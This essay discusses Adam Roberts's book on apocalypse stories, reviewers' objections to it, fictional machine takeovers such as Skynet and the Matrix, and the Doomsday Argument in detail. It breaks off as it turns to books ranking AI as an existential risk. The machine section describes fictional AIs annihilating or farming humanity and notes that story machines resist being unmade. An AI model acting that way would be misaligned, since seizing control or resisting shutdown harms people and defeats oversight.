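# Adam Roberts's "It's the End of the World" on machines and the fear of apocalypse

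## The book and its answer to its own question

*It's the End of the World: But What Are We Really Afraid Of?* (2020) is a short work of cultural criticism by the British writer Adam Roberts. He asks why people keep telling stories about the end of the world, from the Book of Revelation to zombie films. Roberts is Professor of Nineteenth-Century Literature at Royal Holloway, University of London, and has published more than twenty science fiction novels, starting with *Salt* in 2000. His most substantial critical work, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Roberts, Adam*, is *The History of Science Fiction* (2006), which traces the genre back to about 1600 and a clash between Catholic and Protestant ways of viewing the world.

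Elliott & Thompson published *It's the End of the World* on 5 November 2020. Roberts explains in the introduction that he began writing before Covid-19 and finished during the first lockdown, and so watched his speculation about plagues come true around him. The book is a little under 200 pages long. It won the British Science Fiction Association's non-fiction award for 2020, and Locus' *2020 BSFA Awards Winners* (2021) lists an academic study of science fiction and climate change among the works it beat. The voters were fans rather than scholars (members of the association and of Eastercon, the annual British convention), which suits a book that is written for general readers and has jokes in the footnotes.

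### Terms and contents

"Apocalypse" comes from *apokalypsis*, Greek for "unveiling" or "revelation" and the first word of the Book of Revelation in the original. People now use the English word for almost any huge disaster. For Roberts's purposes, an apocalypse is a story in which something destroys the world as people know it, and something is usually revealed or renewed. If survivors or a new world follow the destruction, the story has a reset ending.

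Roberts gives these stories a cultural reading. He treats a story of catastrophe as evidence of what its tellers fear or want, whether or not the catastrophe is likely. One of his examples is the excitement in the press over 21 December 2012, when the Mayan calendar supposedly ran out. Nothing happened, and the frenzy now looks foolish, but it still needs explaining. An existential risk, by contrast, is a danger of human extinction, or of a loss from which humanity could never recover. Whether something poses one depends on facts about asteroids or viruses, not on what anybody feels about them. Likelihood is not Roberts's main concern, though he does discuss how likely his various endings are and finds most of them remote.

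His view of science fiction helps explain why. In an interview for the website Five Books, Alec Ash quoted Roberts's description of the genre as "a metaphorical literature, not a mimetic literature". Mimetic writing reproduces the world realistically. If a zombie plague is a metaphor, it is natural to ask what it stands for rather than how to prepare for one.

Roberts sorts the endings by what causes them:

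| Part | Title | What ends the world | First page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The End is Nigh | (opens with a probability argument for an early end) | 1 |
| 1 | Escaping the Wrath of the Gods: Religious Doomsday | God or gods | 23 |
| 2 | A Swarm of Undead: The Zombie Apocalypse | Zombies | 55 |
| 3 | Bring Out Your Dead: World-ending Plagues | Disease | 79 |
| 4 | The Age of the Machine: Technology Unleashed | Machines, and also aliens | 107 |
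| 5 | Heat Deaths and Eternal Returns: The End of the Universe | Physics | 131 |
| 6 | The World on Fire: Climate Armageddon | Climate change | 155 |
| Epilogue | The End is Never | | 181 |

### From a catastrophe to a fear

In each chapter, Roberts takes a type of catastrophe and collects stories about it from any source he can find, whether scripture, novels, films, pop songs or video games. Meredith Grahl Counts, who reviewed the book for Foreword Reviews, was delighted that he takes comic books as seriously as holy books. Roberts compares the stories to see what recurs and what particular versions change, then names a fear that would account for what he finds.

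In the London Review of Books, Nick Richardson retells the Norse myth of Ragnarök, the end of the world, in which the gods fight a giant serpent, a giant wolf and a fire giant with a flaming sword, while the sun turns black and the stars fall from the sky. Afterwards the gods reappear and the natural world heals. Richardson finds the same renewal in Revelation, with its new heaven and new earth, and in the era of peace that follows the Antichrist's defeat in Islamic tradition. In Hindu mythology the world declines through four ages and starts again every 4,320,000 years.

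Roberts draws from Ragnarök what Alan Jacobs, in his blog post *do I feel fine?*, takes to be the book's central idea. Roberts writes that the Norse ending "turns the universe off and on again" because we cannot come to terms with a total absence of life. We imagine an end to the story and then shrink from going through with it, so one world ends but the world itself never does.

The two claims here are not equally secure. Anyone can check whether stories of the end tend to finish with a renewal, and most do. Richardson reports that most of Roberts's modern examples also have a reset, though no god arranges it. By the end of Max Brooks's novel *World War Z* (2006), the zombies are in retreat, and China and Cuba have become democracies. But "never" is too strong. Jacobs points to exceptions that Roberts himself cites, among them Byron's poem "Darkness" and the last pages of H. G. Wells's *The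 Time Machine*, where the traveller looks out on a lifeless shore under a black sky.

The claim that people write resets *because* they are afraid of a true ending is an inference, and there is a more mundane explanation. Storytellers may keep a few survivors for much the same reason that they keep a narrator, which is that a story needs somebody left to see what happens. Richardson comes close to this when he remarks that a world with nobody in it can only be hinted at, since we would have to be there perceiving it to describe it. Storytellers may also know what their audience likes. Krista, a reviewer on Goodreads, notes that Roberts borrows J. R. R. Tolkien's word "eucatastrophe", meaning a sudden happy turn that rescues the hero from doom at the last minute, and agrees with Tolkien that these are the stories we like best. But people can like a happy turn without being unable to face a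 story that lacks one.

With zombies the procedure gives a less tidy result. Annabel, in *It's the End of the World by Adam Roberts*, a review for the site Shiny New Books, traces the zombie to Haitian voodoo, where it was a corpse that a sorcerer had revived and controlled. Later storytellers dropped the sorcerer and set the creatures loose in crowds, and some, such as Danny Boyle in the film *28 Days Later*, made them fast. Simon B, another Goodreads reviewer, understood the chapter to say that zombies express old fears of slavery and endless labour, which more recent stories have turned into complaints about consumerism. Roberts goes further, suggesting that the "secret core" of the zombie story may be that it describes "not the end of humans as a species but of our very humanity". On this account, zombies are frightening because they used to be people and still look like them, and because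 the same could happen to us. He even treats Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, which has no walking corpses, as a kind of zombie story.

Jacobs rightly found the comparison with Huxley very stimulating, but it also shows how widely the method can be applied. A reading that covers both a rotting cadaver and a well-fed citizen of Huxley's World State will be hard to prove wrong. Slavery, drudgery, shopping and the loss of the self all fit the zombie fairly well, and comparing more zombie stories will not show which of them grips an audience. Roberts is right to say only "may be", because settling the question would take evidence from outside the stories, such as when and where a given version caught on.

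### The answer in the epilogue

The publisher's description offers four candidates for the real fear: that the universe is indifferent to us, that we cannot control our surroundings, that people are capable of enormous damage, and that each of us will die. Roberts finds something in all of them, but he treats the fear of death as the most basic. In the introduction, he uses the Latin phrase *timor mortis*, the fear of dying, and proposes that stories of the end "project our personal mortality onto the world". Each of us will die, and some day the world will too, so imagining the end of the world is a way of thinking about our own deaths. Roberts similarly argues in the plague chapter that most diseases that terrify us could not kill everyone, but that when we imagine the apocalypse, we naturally take what happens to one body and spread it across the globe.

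A second strand comes from his work as a novelist. He writes that knowing how a story ends helps us see what was important in it. Readers can look back on a fictional world after it has ended, which they can't do with their own lives. By the epilogue, Roberts has joined the two strands. He argues that we are mortal in a universe indifferent to the fact, and that we tell these stories to give our mortality some shape and meaning. They "impose order on an uncaring and chaotic universe" and leave us with a fantasy of understanding and control.

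Some of the material in the book supports its answer. If people are mapping their own deaths onto the world, one would expect them to place the end within their own lifetimes, and many do. Richardson repeats figures from an article that Roberts quotes: 41 per cent of Americans believed that Jesus would return before 2050, and 83 per cent of Muslims in Afghanistan expected to live to see the Mahdi, the messiah of the end times. But religious teaching would produce the same numbers, because people tend to repeat what their preachers tell them about how near the end is.

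Other material fits the thesis less well. In the chapter on the end of the universe, Roberts calls *Groundhog Day*, the comedy in which a man relives one day over and over, "a masterpiece of supreme existential terror". In a footnote he asks how long the hero must have been stuck there to learn jazz piano, ice sculpture and French. But the horror here is of a life that will not end. Roberts would probably reply that both fears concern the shape of a life, since we need it to end and also dread its ending, but that makes the thesis vaguer. Annabel thought the fear of change belonged next to the fear of death. Scott Rhee, who enjoyed the book, summed it up on Goodreads as the idea that we are all afraid of dying, and admitted that this was not much of a surprise when put that way. The particular readings, of judgement, lost humanity and dependence on other people, are more informative than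 the general answer they lead up to.

### Objections

Reviewers mostly liked the book, and several praised its range and its jokes. Nicholas Whyte, who usually likes Roberts's non-fiction, thought the analysis was light. He also could find no support for Roberts's claim that the mother of Li Hong, a seventh-century Chinese prince, had him poisoned because many people believed he was the promised messiah. Three other reviewers liked the book more than Whyte did but raised problems with its argument.

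Ken MacLeod, in a review of *It's the End of the World* for the magazine Shoreline of Infinity, accepts that the mortality thesis may hold for individuals. His own experience makes him doubt even that slightly, because he is in his sixties and finds catastrophe less fascinating than he did in his teens. If the fascination came from the prospect of death, he would expect it to grow with age. His larger point is that private fears may explain why a story takes hold of a particular person, but the story has to be in circulation first, and why it exists and spreads is a social question. His best example is the heat death of the universe, the state in which no usable energy remains. The idea seems to have haunted many people in the 1920s and 1930s but to worry few people now.

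This looks right. People in every decade have known that they would die, so that knowledge cannot explain why one doom takes hold in the 1930s and another in the 1980s. The mortality thesis can still explain why stories of this general sort attract people in any period. Roberts does consider history, and MacLeod credits him with tying Revelation firmly to its setting, the crushing defeat of the Jewish revolt against Rome, and with following its revivals in later crises, from the year 1000 to the Cold War of the 1980s. MacLeod would like Roberts to treat the other dooms the same way.

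Jacobs objects to Roberts's claim, in his final pages, that the stories give us a fantasy of "understanding and control". In Jacobs's view, the phrase runs together two things that may not even come from the same impulse, since a person might understand that nobody controls the world. If Byron and Wells are right and everything ends in darkness, understanding this gives us control over nothing, except perhaps our own hopes. The Stoics thought this kind of self-command was worth having, but for the poet Philip Larkin, courage in the face of death only means not frightening other people. Jacobs sides with Larkin and says that mastering one's fear is not the control any of us wants.

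None of this undermines the mortality thesis, which Jacobs counts among Roberts's key points and does not dispute. But the account of the comfort people get needs revising. A reset ending may well offer a fantasy of control, since somebody survives and starts again. "Darkness" offers no such fantasy, and people still read it, so at least some readers of these stories must want something else. Jacobs, who is a Christian, adds that for him the whole matter depends on whether Christ rose from the dead. A reader who believes he did will not regard the new heaven and new earth as a fantasy.

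Richardson makes the strongest objection. He agrees with Roberts about the reset but thinks it undermines the book's subtitle. A story in which the wicked burn, the world heals and humanity gets a second chance is "something we crave far more than we fear". Even the horrors are oddly comforting, because they make clear what we are doing here and who is responsible. If most of the stories in the book are of this kind, they are evidence of what we wish for and a poor guide to what frightens us. Richardson would look instead at the exceptions, such as the passage from *The Time Machine* that Roberts quotes in his chapter on the end of the universe. He thinks it comes much nearer to our worst fears, which he calls the "world-without-us", a phrase from the philosopher Eugene Thacker's *In the Dust of This Planet* (2011).

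Richardson accepts the reset pattern, since his own argument depends on it, but he shows that the pattern alone doesn't establish a fear. Roberts could restore the link only by arguing that a wish for renewal is a fear of extinction softened by a storyteller. He more or less says this about Ragnarök. It is a reasonable guess, though it lets him count both comforting and bleak endings as evidence for the same fear. The two men disagree less about death than they first seem to, because each of us also leaves behind a world without us, at least from our own point of view. But when one person dies, others are left to remember them, and on Wells's beach there is nobody. Richardson also suggests that a world where people go on existing but have stopped being human would be worse than an empty one. Zombies would inherit such a world if they won, which they never do in the stories, but he thinks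 we may get there without them, by becoming so dependent on our technology that we can no longer look after ourselves.

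## What the book says about machines

Roberts discusses machines in his fourth chapter, "The Age of the Machine: Technology Unleashed", which is 24 pages long and also covers alien invaders. The account below is second-hand and rather thin, because it relies on reviewers and most of them give the chapter only a sentence or two. They are clearest about its examples. Annabel, who calls this part of the book "Technical Armageddons", and a Goodreads reviewer called Paul both name *The Matrix* and *The Terminator*. Krista warns that Roberts gives away the plot of all three volumes of Liu Cixin's *Remembrance of Earth's Past*, a Chinese trilogy about an alien invasion. He presumably does so in the part of the chapter about aliens.

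### The fear behind the machines

Scott Rhee gives the most direct answer, summing up the book's view of robots and evil AI as "a fear of technology and death". He summarizes other chapters the same way, with zombies expressing a fear of mob mentality and death, and pandemics a fear of illness and death. Since death appears in every summary, only the fear of technology is specific to machines, and that explains little. Anyone frightened by a story about killer robots is presumably uneasy about technology, but Rhee's phrase doesn't explain why. He may have condensed a better argument from the book.

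Simon B found some thoughtful points in the chapter and, in brackets, notes several familiar ideas from left-wing theory. He sees two features of capitalism behind the stories of machines turning on humanity. One is its "metabolic rift", the break it makes in the exchange of materials between people and nature. The other is its "rising organic composition of capital", which means that firms spend more and more on machinery and materials compared with wages. He sees anxieties about empire behind the stories of rapacious aliens.

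Simon B probably supplied this economic argument himself rather than taking it from Roberts. He goes on to complain that the climate chapter relies too much on the idea that human brains cannot handle long-term problems, and neglects social explanations. That would be an odd complaint to make about a critic who had just traced killer robots to the economics of the capitalist firm. Roberts could have used an economic explanation for robots and a psychological one for climate, but that is less likely.

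In an interview with Ash around 2011, Roberts gave his own reading of *The Matrix*, or at least an early version of it. He took the film to be comparing a dull office job to life inside a computer-generated virtual reality. The film goes further than a simile by making the comparison literally true, which produces strange effects that a realistic film about an office could not. In Roberts's example, calling Achilles a lion credits him with courage but also conjures up a peculiar creature that is part man and part animal. On this reading of the film, about which Roberts may have changed his mind by 2020, the machines stand for an employer, and the fear is of spending one's life on somebody else's business without noticing.

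The publisher of the Russian edition also asks, in its advertising, what we can learn about epidemics from *The Matrix*. This is probably an allusion to the scene in which Agent Smith, one of the programs that police the virtual world, tells a prisoner that human beings are a disease. If so, Roberts uses the film in his discussion of plague as well. The same film can then illustrate office work, infection and AI takeover, which makes it harder to match each kind of apocalypse with its own fear.

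### How likely he thinks a takeover is

According to Annabel, Roberts argues that none of his endings will happen, or at least not soon. She does not give his reasons about machines, and readers came away with different impressions. Paul was thankful that such ideas exist mostly in the minds of science fiction writers, but he also complained that "some bright spark" had thought of giving AI weapons. Jen Tidman found every ending except the gods and the zombies "frighteningly feasible". On Simon & Schuster's website, the book's description includes the question "Are we doomed?" and the answer "Probably not", but this refers to doom of every kind, not machines in particular.

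Krista's summary gives more of the reasoning for calm. The gods seem unwilling or unable to destroy what they made, the sun has fuel for billions of years, and disease can be devastating without ending the world. The chance that one dramatic event will extinguish all life therefore seems small. But these arguments don't apply to machines, because a machine like Skynet, the computer in *The Terminator*, could eliminate people and leave other life alone. The safest conclusion is that Roberts thought a machine takeover unlikely in the near future, but his reviewers did not report his reasons.

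### Why the aliens are there too

MacLeod lists machines and aliens separately and says that Roberts covers the world's destroyers in "successive chapters", but the table of contents shows a single chapter on both. Reviewers do not explain why. The chapter title suggests one reason, that invaders from space usually win because they have better technology. H. G. Wells's Martians in *The War of the Worlds* (1898) can barely drag themselves about in Earth's gravity, but their walking machines and heat rays empty London.

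The Ash interview suggests another reason. Roberts said that the big social questions of the twentieth century were about encountering otherness, such as differences of race, gender and sexual orientation. He thought science fiction was well placed to deal with them, because a writer who transfers race onto aliens can escape the baggage that readers bring to a historical account. A robot would serve this purpose about as well as an alien, since both, unlike a virus, have plans of their own and minds different from ours. Simon B's remark about empire also fits here. Wells would have agreed with it, since early in the novel he compares the Martians to the European settlers who exterminated the Tasmanians.

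Still, this pairing obscures the fact that people make the machines that turn on them, whereas the Martians come from elsewhere and their arrival is bad luck. Roberts showed that he is aware of this difference when he discussed Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* with Ash. Victor Frankenstein tears up the female creature he is building because he fears that she and the first creature will breed and fill the world with monsters. Roberts thinks the novel owes part of its power to "the terror of generation", by which he means fear of whatever will inherit from us.

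Roberts found a similar fear in Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* (1953). Aliens impose a utopia on Earth by force, but what disturbed Roberts most was what happens to the human children. He connected this with parenthood: "Your child will outlive you, her life is your death." The fear of making something that will outlast us and is not like us is much sharper than a fear of technology. It also suits Roberts's thesis about mortality, because the makers' own death is part of what they fear. Roberts was discussing a monster and some children, and the idea could easily extend to robots, but none of his reviewers describes him making that connection.

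### The two films, using Roberts's method

The comparison of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* here applies Roberts's method. Reviewers do not report him comparing the two films in detail, so the results should not be attributed to him.

| | *The Terminator* (1984) | *The Matrix* (1999) |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the machines? | People did. Skynet is a computer for the American military. | People did, early in the twenty-first century, and they were proud of it. |
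| What do the machines do to people? | Skynet decides that everyone is a threat, starts a nuclear war and hunts the survivors. | They farm people for energy and occupy their minds with a simulation of 1999. |
| Who survives? | A resistance movement under John Connor. | Most people, as captives, and a free community in an underground city. |
| What is there to hope for at the end? | The resistance will win. John's mother, pregnant with him, drives off to prepare. | The hero, Neo, has mastered the simulation and promises to show the captives a world without it. |

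The reset pattern fits both films, though neither gets as far as a restored world. In *The Terminator*, humans are so certain to win that Skynet has to send a killer back in time to prevent the birth of their victorious general. The first sequel calls the nuclear attack Judgment Day, which connects it with Revelation. Richardson says that the pattern holds for modern stories, including those about AI takeovers, and these two films support his claim.

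The later *Matrix* films complicate the idea that a reset is comforting. In *The Matrix Reloaded* (2003), Neo learns that the machines have already destroyed the free city five times, and each time have let a few chosen people found it again. Rebuilding keeps the human rebels manageable, which makes the reset part of their imprisonment. The trilogy still ends in renewal, with a truce and a sunrise.

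The films also show what Roberts gains by reading science fiction as metaphor. *Don't panic about Skynet-style superintelligence*, an article on the Institution of Engineering and Technology's website, jokes about people being turned into "the most inefficient batteries ever conceived". This is a fair criticism of the engineering in *The Matrix*, since a human body takes in more energy as food than anyone could get back from it. But if the machines stand for an employer, the batteries make sense as its staff.

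### Whether another destroyer would do

One way to test whether a story is really about machines is to replace them with something else. If zombies replaced Skynet, most of the future in *The Terminator* would stay the same, including the ruined cities, the people in hiding and the general who leads them to victory. The reset would be just as satisfying, so it cannot explain what is frightening about machines in particular.

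Replacing the machines with zombies would spoil the story of where the danger came from. Somebody designed Skynet and could have decided not to. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Sarah Connor sets out to kill the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet, then persuades him to help her destroy the research. Zombies usually have no inventor who could be stopped. In *28 Days Later*, however, the infection escapes from a laboratory, which makes the film a little more like a machine story.

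Human origin alone doesn't set machines apart, because people also cause climate change. MacLeod liked the climate chapter for drawing from this the hopeful moral that people may be able to unmake what they have made. Machines in stories have purposes and can carry on without us, and they tend to resist being unmade.

Karel Čapek combined these ideas at the very beginning, in *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that gave us the word "robot". His artificial workers kill everyone except one elderly builder. In the last act he finds that two of the robots have fallen in love, and he sends them out as a new Adam and Eve. This is a reset ending, but the beneficiaries are not human. Krista's summary of Roberts includes the soothing thought that when we go there will always be something to take our place, perhaps another species. *R.U.R.* shows those successors on stage. Whether that is consoling must depend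 on how one feels about them. Fear of death alone doesn't explain that feeling, since we would be just as dead with no heirs.

### Machines that look after people

The machines discussed so far have all been enemies. Richardson adds to the book two stories in which machines do what people want, and people become helplessly dependent on them, as he warns. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells where a vast machine supplies food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. They gradually come to worship it, and nobody still understands how all of it works. When it begins to fail, they put up with each fault until it stops and they die. In the Pixar film *Wall-E* (2008), the descendants of people who abandoned a polluted Earth have spent seven centuries aboard a starship. Robots bring them everything, and they ride in floating chairs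 because they can barely walk.

Richardson calls this a cross between the zombie apocalypse and the AI apocalypse. Writing during the pandemic, he thought that shuffling around at home in front of a laptop, waiting for a delivery, had brought it uncomfortably close. He suggests that perhaps the reason we don't fear it is that it has already started.

The fear of becoming dependent is specific to machines, because people do not come to rely on zombies or plagues. It also appears in *The Matrix*, though Richardson does not mention the film. Neo's mentor warns him that many of the captives depend on the system so completely that they would fight to protect it, and one of the rebels betrays the others in return for a comfortable life back inside.

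Richardson objects that Roberts's examples end with a reset, but both of his own do too. As Forster's hero dies, he tells his mother that he has met people living on the surface, who will carry on. The passengers in *Wall-E* return to Earth and start planting. Richardson could reply that the fear comes from the long middle, when people are helpless, and that the ending only lets the audience go home happy. That seems right, but Roberts could defend *The Terminator* just as well with the same argument.

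Since 2020 Roberts has returned to computers as a novelist. The summary of a podcast about his later history of fantasy, Plutopia News Network's *Adam Roberts*, lists AI among the things that may reshape imagination and the ways people escape into other worlds, a milder prospect than catastrophe. Roberts (2026), in *Lad and the Devil*, a short story on his Substack, is closer to *The Matrix*. A woman called Sheri Hazard finds herself in a dark forest whose trees are really computer hardware. Her guide is the computer itself, in the form of a grave, slender man in a green suit, whom mocking humans have named Count Peter because it sounds like "computer". He has beautiful manners, and he tells her that dawn never comes there. Reading the story as a forecast would be a mistake, especially since Roberts told Ash that prediction is not the business of science fiction.

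## The Doomsday Argument at the start of the book

Roberts opens *It's the End of the World* with a prediction, though he may think that prediction is not the business of science fiction. His introduction presents the Doomsday Argument, which concludes from our place in the order of human births that humanity is more likely to end early than we thought. As MacLeod summarizes it, if humanity had a long future, we would more probably be alive then than now, so our being alive now makes it more likely that nobody will be alive in a few hundred years. Annabel says that the reasoning "predicts, but doesn't prove" Doom Soon, the hypothesis that few humans will ever live. The rival hypothesis, Doom Delayed, is that very many will. Roberts returns to both throughout the book.

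The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989 and defended it at length in *The End of the World* (1996). This history comes from *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter in *Anthropic Bias* (2002) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk. Bostrom thinks the argument fails, but for different reasons than most people give. In the next chapter, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, he estimates that he has come across over a hundred objections, many of which contradict one another.

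### Two tubs of balls

According to Annabel, Roberts uses the example of two tubs, one holding 10 numbered balls and the other 100. You draw ball number 3 without knowing which tub it came from. Mark Greenberg used the same numbers, and the names Doom Soon and Doom Delayed, in his London Review of Books review of Leslie's book, so Roberts probably took them from Greenberg or Leslie.

Suppose a coin toss decided which tub you drew from, so that each starts with a probability of 1/2. The small tub yields ball 3 one time in 10, and the large tub one time in 100. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells us to multiply each starting probability by the chance of seeing what we saw:

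- Small tub: 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20
- Large tub: 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200

The first result is ten times the second, and the two probabilities must add up to one. The small tub therefore has a probability of 10/11, or about 91%, and the large tub has a probability of 1/11.

Any ball from 1 to 10 would have given the same answer as ball 3, and ball 11 or above would have ruled out the small tub. Greenberg points out that with tubs of 20 and 40 balls, drawing number 20 would favour the smaller tub, even though 20 is halfway to 40. The calculation depends only on how probable our position is under each hypothesis, although Leslie often says that a long future would make us "exceptionally early".

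### From balls to people

The argument applies this to humanity by replacing the numbers on the balls with birth ranks. Your birth rank is your position in the order of all human births, which is near 100 billion for people alive now. Suppose that 200 billion humans will ever live if Doom Soon is true and 200 trillion if Doom Delayed is true, and that Doom Soon has a probability of only 1% based on the ordinary evidence about wars, diseases and asteroids.

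| | Doom Soon | Doom Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Humans who will ever live | 200 billion | 200 trillion |
| Starting probability | 1% | 99% |
| Chance of having our birth rank | 1 in 200 billion | 1 in 200 trillion |
| Relative weight after multiplying | 1,000 | 99 |
| Probability after counting birth rank | about 91% | about 9% |

Our birth rank is a thousand times more probable under Doom Soon, so odds of 99 to 1 against it become odds of 1,000 to 99 in its favour. Bostrom used a rank of 60 billion, but any rank up to 200 billion gives the same result.

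The result depends heavily on the starting probability of Doom Soon. A probability of 5% rises to 98%, but one in a million rises only to about 0.1%. Roberts can therefore open with the argument and still find most of his endings remote. "Predicts" is a little too strong a word for what the argument does, because it raises an estimate that we must get from somewhere else.

The calculation also doesn't give a date, because it counts births rather than years. If far fewer people were born each year, humanity could last much longer without adding many births to the total. *Anthropic principle in cosmology* (Carter, 2004) allows for this, saying that the population may either end suddenly in a catastrophe or decline gradually over a long time. *The Doomsday Calculation*, Poundstone's popular account, gives even odds of extinction within 760 years, but that figure comes from a different version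 of the argument by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. Bostrom rejects Gott's version because it ignores the ordinary evidence about risks.

Using only two hypotheses also makes the change in probability look more dramatic. In *Reasoning about doom*, Schwarz spreads the starting probability evenly over every possible total from one person to 10 to the power of 100. Each small total still becomes more probable relative to each large one, but there are so many more large totals that we probably belong to the first half of humanity. Although an even spread is hardly realistic, it shows that the 91% depends partly on the figures chosen.

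### Are we a random draw?

The calculation assumes that each of us may reason as if we were drawn at random from all the humans who will ever live. Bostrom calls this the Self-Sampling Assumption. Greenberg objects that nobody has drawn us at random. If balls 11 to 100 were so heavy that they sank out of reach to the bottom of the tub, we could learn nothing about whether they were there from drawing ball 3. People who have not been born yet are similarly out of reach, since only someone alive now can be considering the argument now.

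Bostrom replies in *A Critical Look at Mark Greenberg's attempted refutation of the Doomsday argument* (2001) that the assumption concerns what we should believe, not how we came to be born. He imagines that you lose your memory and then learn that either 200 billion or 200 trillion people will ever live. Not knowing your birth rank, you would have no reason to favour one position over another. If you then learned you were the 60 billionth person, you should revise your beliefs as you would with the balls.

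This answers the complaint that there was no lottery. But Bostrom admits in *Anthropic Bias* that it is hard to describe a person who knows everything we know about the dangers facing humanity but nothing about their own birth rank. Without such a case, someone who rejects the assumption is not obviously mistaken.

The argument also depends on who counts as human. Leslie thought that machines people would want to call human were unlikely in the next few centuries. Bostrom replied that many who had studied the matter expected machines to think at a human level before 2050. If the robots who inherit the Earth in *R.U.R.* counted as human and went on to number trillions, their victory would belong under Doom Delayed, and the argument would give a reason to think such a takeover less likely.

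### MacLeod's descendants

MacLeod grants that the statistics may be flawless but suspects that the argument goes wrong somewhere. He imagines our descendants expecting to fill the galaxy and wondering at how unlikely it is that they live "when a mere quadrillion of us inhabit the Sagittarius Arm". If they concluded that doom was near and humanity went on to fill the galaxy, they would be wrong. Other critics have made the same point about ancient Romans and Cro-Magnons, who could have used the argument and would have been badly mistaken.

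The usual reply is that a good method can mislead some of the people who use it. If every human who ever lives guesses that they are not among the first tenth, 90% of them will be right, however long history lasts. The Cro-Magnons were unlucky enough to be in the other 10%. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, compare them to people born in Monaco. Someone who knew nothing about national populations might start with even odds that Monaco had more people than the United States, then raise this to three in four on learning that they were born in Monaco. Their conclusion would be wrong even though they had reasoned correctly from what they knew.

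This answers MacLeod's joke but not, I think, the doubt behind it. The 90% includes everyone in a history, whereas we already know roughly where we are in ours. If there were a hundred separate human histories, one ending at 200 billion people and 99 at 200 trillion, each would contain exactly one person with a birth rank of 100 billion. If all hundred of these people predicted Doom Soon, only one would be right, which is the probability we started with.

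*The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2000) raises the same difficulty with a repeated coin toss. Leslie accepted that his reasoning would not work if there were many such histories, but he thought that with only one, we should not judge a probability by the bets that would pay off over endless repetitions. Olum finds this strange, and it is a large assumption for the argument to depend on.

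### Counting our own existence

Greenberg's second objection leads to the best-known reply to the Doomsday Argument. Both tubs contain a ball 3, but you might not have existed if only 200 billion people were ever born. A longer history would give you more chances to exist. Perhaps, then, you should treat your existence as evidence for a larger population, a principle that Bostrom calls the Self-Indication Assumption.

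The principle exactly cancels the Doomsday Argument. Doom Delayed has a thousand times as many people as Doom Soon, so your existence raises the odds against Doom Soon from 99:1 to 99,000:1. Your birth rank then lowers them by the same factor, back to 99:1, which makes the probability of Doom Soon 1% again.

This principle has a drawback when we don't know our birth rank. Bostrom imagines physicists choosing between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a simple experiment when a "presumptuous philosopher" tells them not to bother, because the more populous theory is already about a trillion times more likely. The principle would also make us certain that the universe is infinite, if we gave this any chance at all to begin with.

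Olum is willing to side with the philosopher, though he also suggests that a theory may deserve less initial trust the bigger the universe it proposes. This penalty could make the physicists' experiment worth running. But if we also applied it to the size of humanity's future, we would restore the preference for small populations that we had just removed.

*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), by Radford Neal, reaches 1% in a different way. Neal uses all the evidence except the fact that he is the person who has it. From his birth rank he can then conclude only that at least that many humans will be born, which is true under both hypotheses. Brewer and colleagues object that this method has the philosopher's fault too. If her starting assumptions allowed life to be anything from very rare to very common, a woman who had spent her whole life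 in a cell could become 99.9% sure that it arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets. Brewer and colleagues keep the Doomsday Argument's shift toward smaller totals, but consider it fairly modest and easily outweighed by good evidence about the future.

Accepting the Doomsday Argument also has absurd results. Schwarz imagines a device that will either destroy humanity or ensure its survival for millions of years, depending on whether an unmeasured digit of some physical constant is even or odd. A 50% chance of each seems reasonable. But if an even digit means doom, then by the Doomsday Argument our low birth rank makes the digit almost certainly even. A believer in the argument could therefore tell physicists the answer before they had measured anything.

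Neither side can therefore claim that common sense supports it, and the 91% figure is not an established result. Even if we reject the original argument, a similar problem may remain. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Andreas Mogensen argues that birth rank adds nothing to what we already know from being here now, but he offers a new argument based on our importance. If we can decide whether humanity survives a dangerous period, and a vast and safe future follows, we are among the most influential people who will ever live. That position is surprising, but less so if humanity ends soon. With a starting probability of 5%, his version also reaches about 98%. He thinks we can escape it by becoming much less confident that we can affect the distant future.

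### The people who are left to judge

The starting probability has its own bias, which MacLeod mentions when explaining why catastrophe worries him less than it used to. If there are many universes, he says, his complacency is "survivorship bias", because he may be one of the few versions of himself who survived the Cuban Missile Crisis and later nuclear close calls.

Suppose that five crises each had an even chance of killing everyone. Humanity would survive all five in only one history in 32, but the survivors would have the same record of survival as people in a much safer world. If they took that record as proof that the danger had been small, they would be badly wrong, and they would begin the Doomsday calculation with too low an estimate of the risk.

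MacLeod's warning applies fully only to disasters that leave nobody to study them, and a nuclear war might well have left many survivors. The warning also conflicts with the Self-Indication Assumption, which treats our existence as evidence for worlds with more people in them. Safer worlds have more survivors, so under this assumption our existence is evidence that the crises were less dangerous. A reader who uses the assumption to reject the Doomsday Argument also has to give up some of MacLeod's warning.

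### No particular doom

The Doomsday Argument is an odd introduction to a book that treats each kind of ending separately, because it applies to all of them alike. If machines account for 0.2 percentage points of the original 1% and everything else for the remaining 0.8, the calculation raises the probability for machines to about 18% and for the rest to about 73%. Machines are still a fifth of the danger, and someone who had given them no chance of ending humanity would still give them none.

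Reducing a particular danger still helps. Bostrom explains in *A Primer on the Doomsday Argument* that a lower starting probability gives a lower final one. With the figures used here, cutting the original risk from 1% to 0.1% would lower the final probability from 91% to 50%. But the argument can't be used to decide which danger to work on. Assigning machines a fifth of the original 1%, rather than none of it or nearly all of it, requires evidence about machines.

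## Explaining a fear and judging a danger

Two well-known books argue that machines pose a large share of the danger. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, published *The Precipice* in March 2020, eight months before Roberts's book. He surveys the existential risks of the next hundred years and ranks AI as the largest. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and they mean the title literally. Unlike Roberts, these writers want to know what machines will do, so they need premises about machines.

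### Four premises about machines

The books differ a good deal in tone and confidence, but the same four premises will serve for both:

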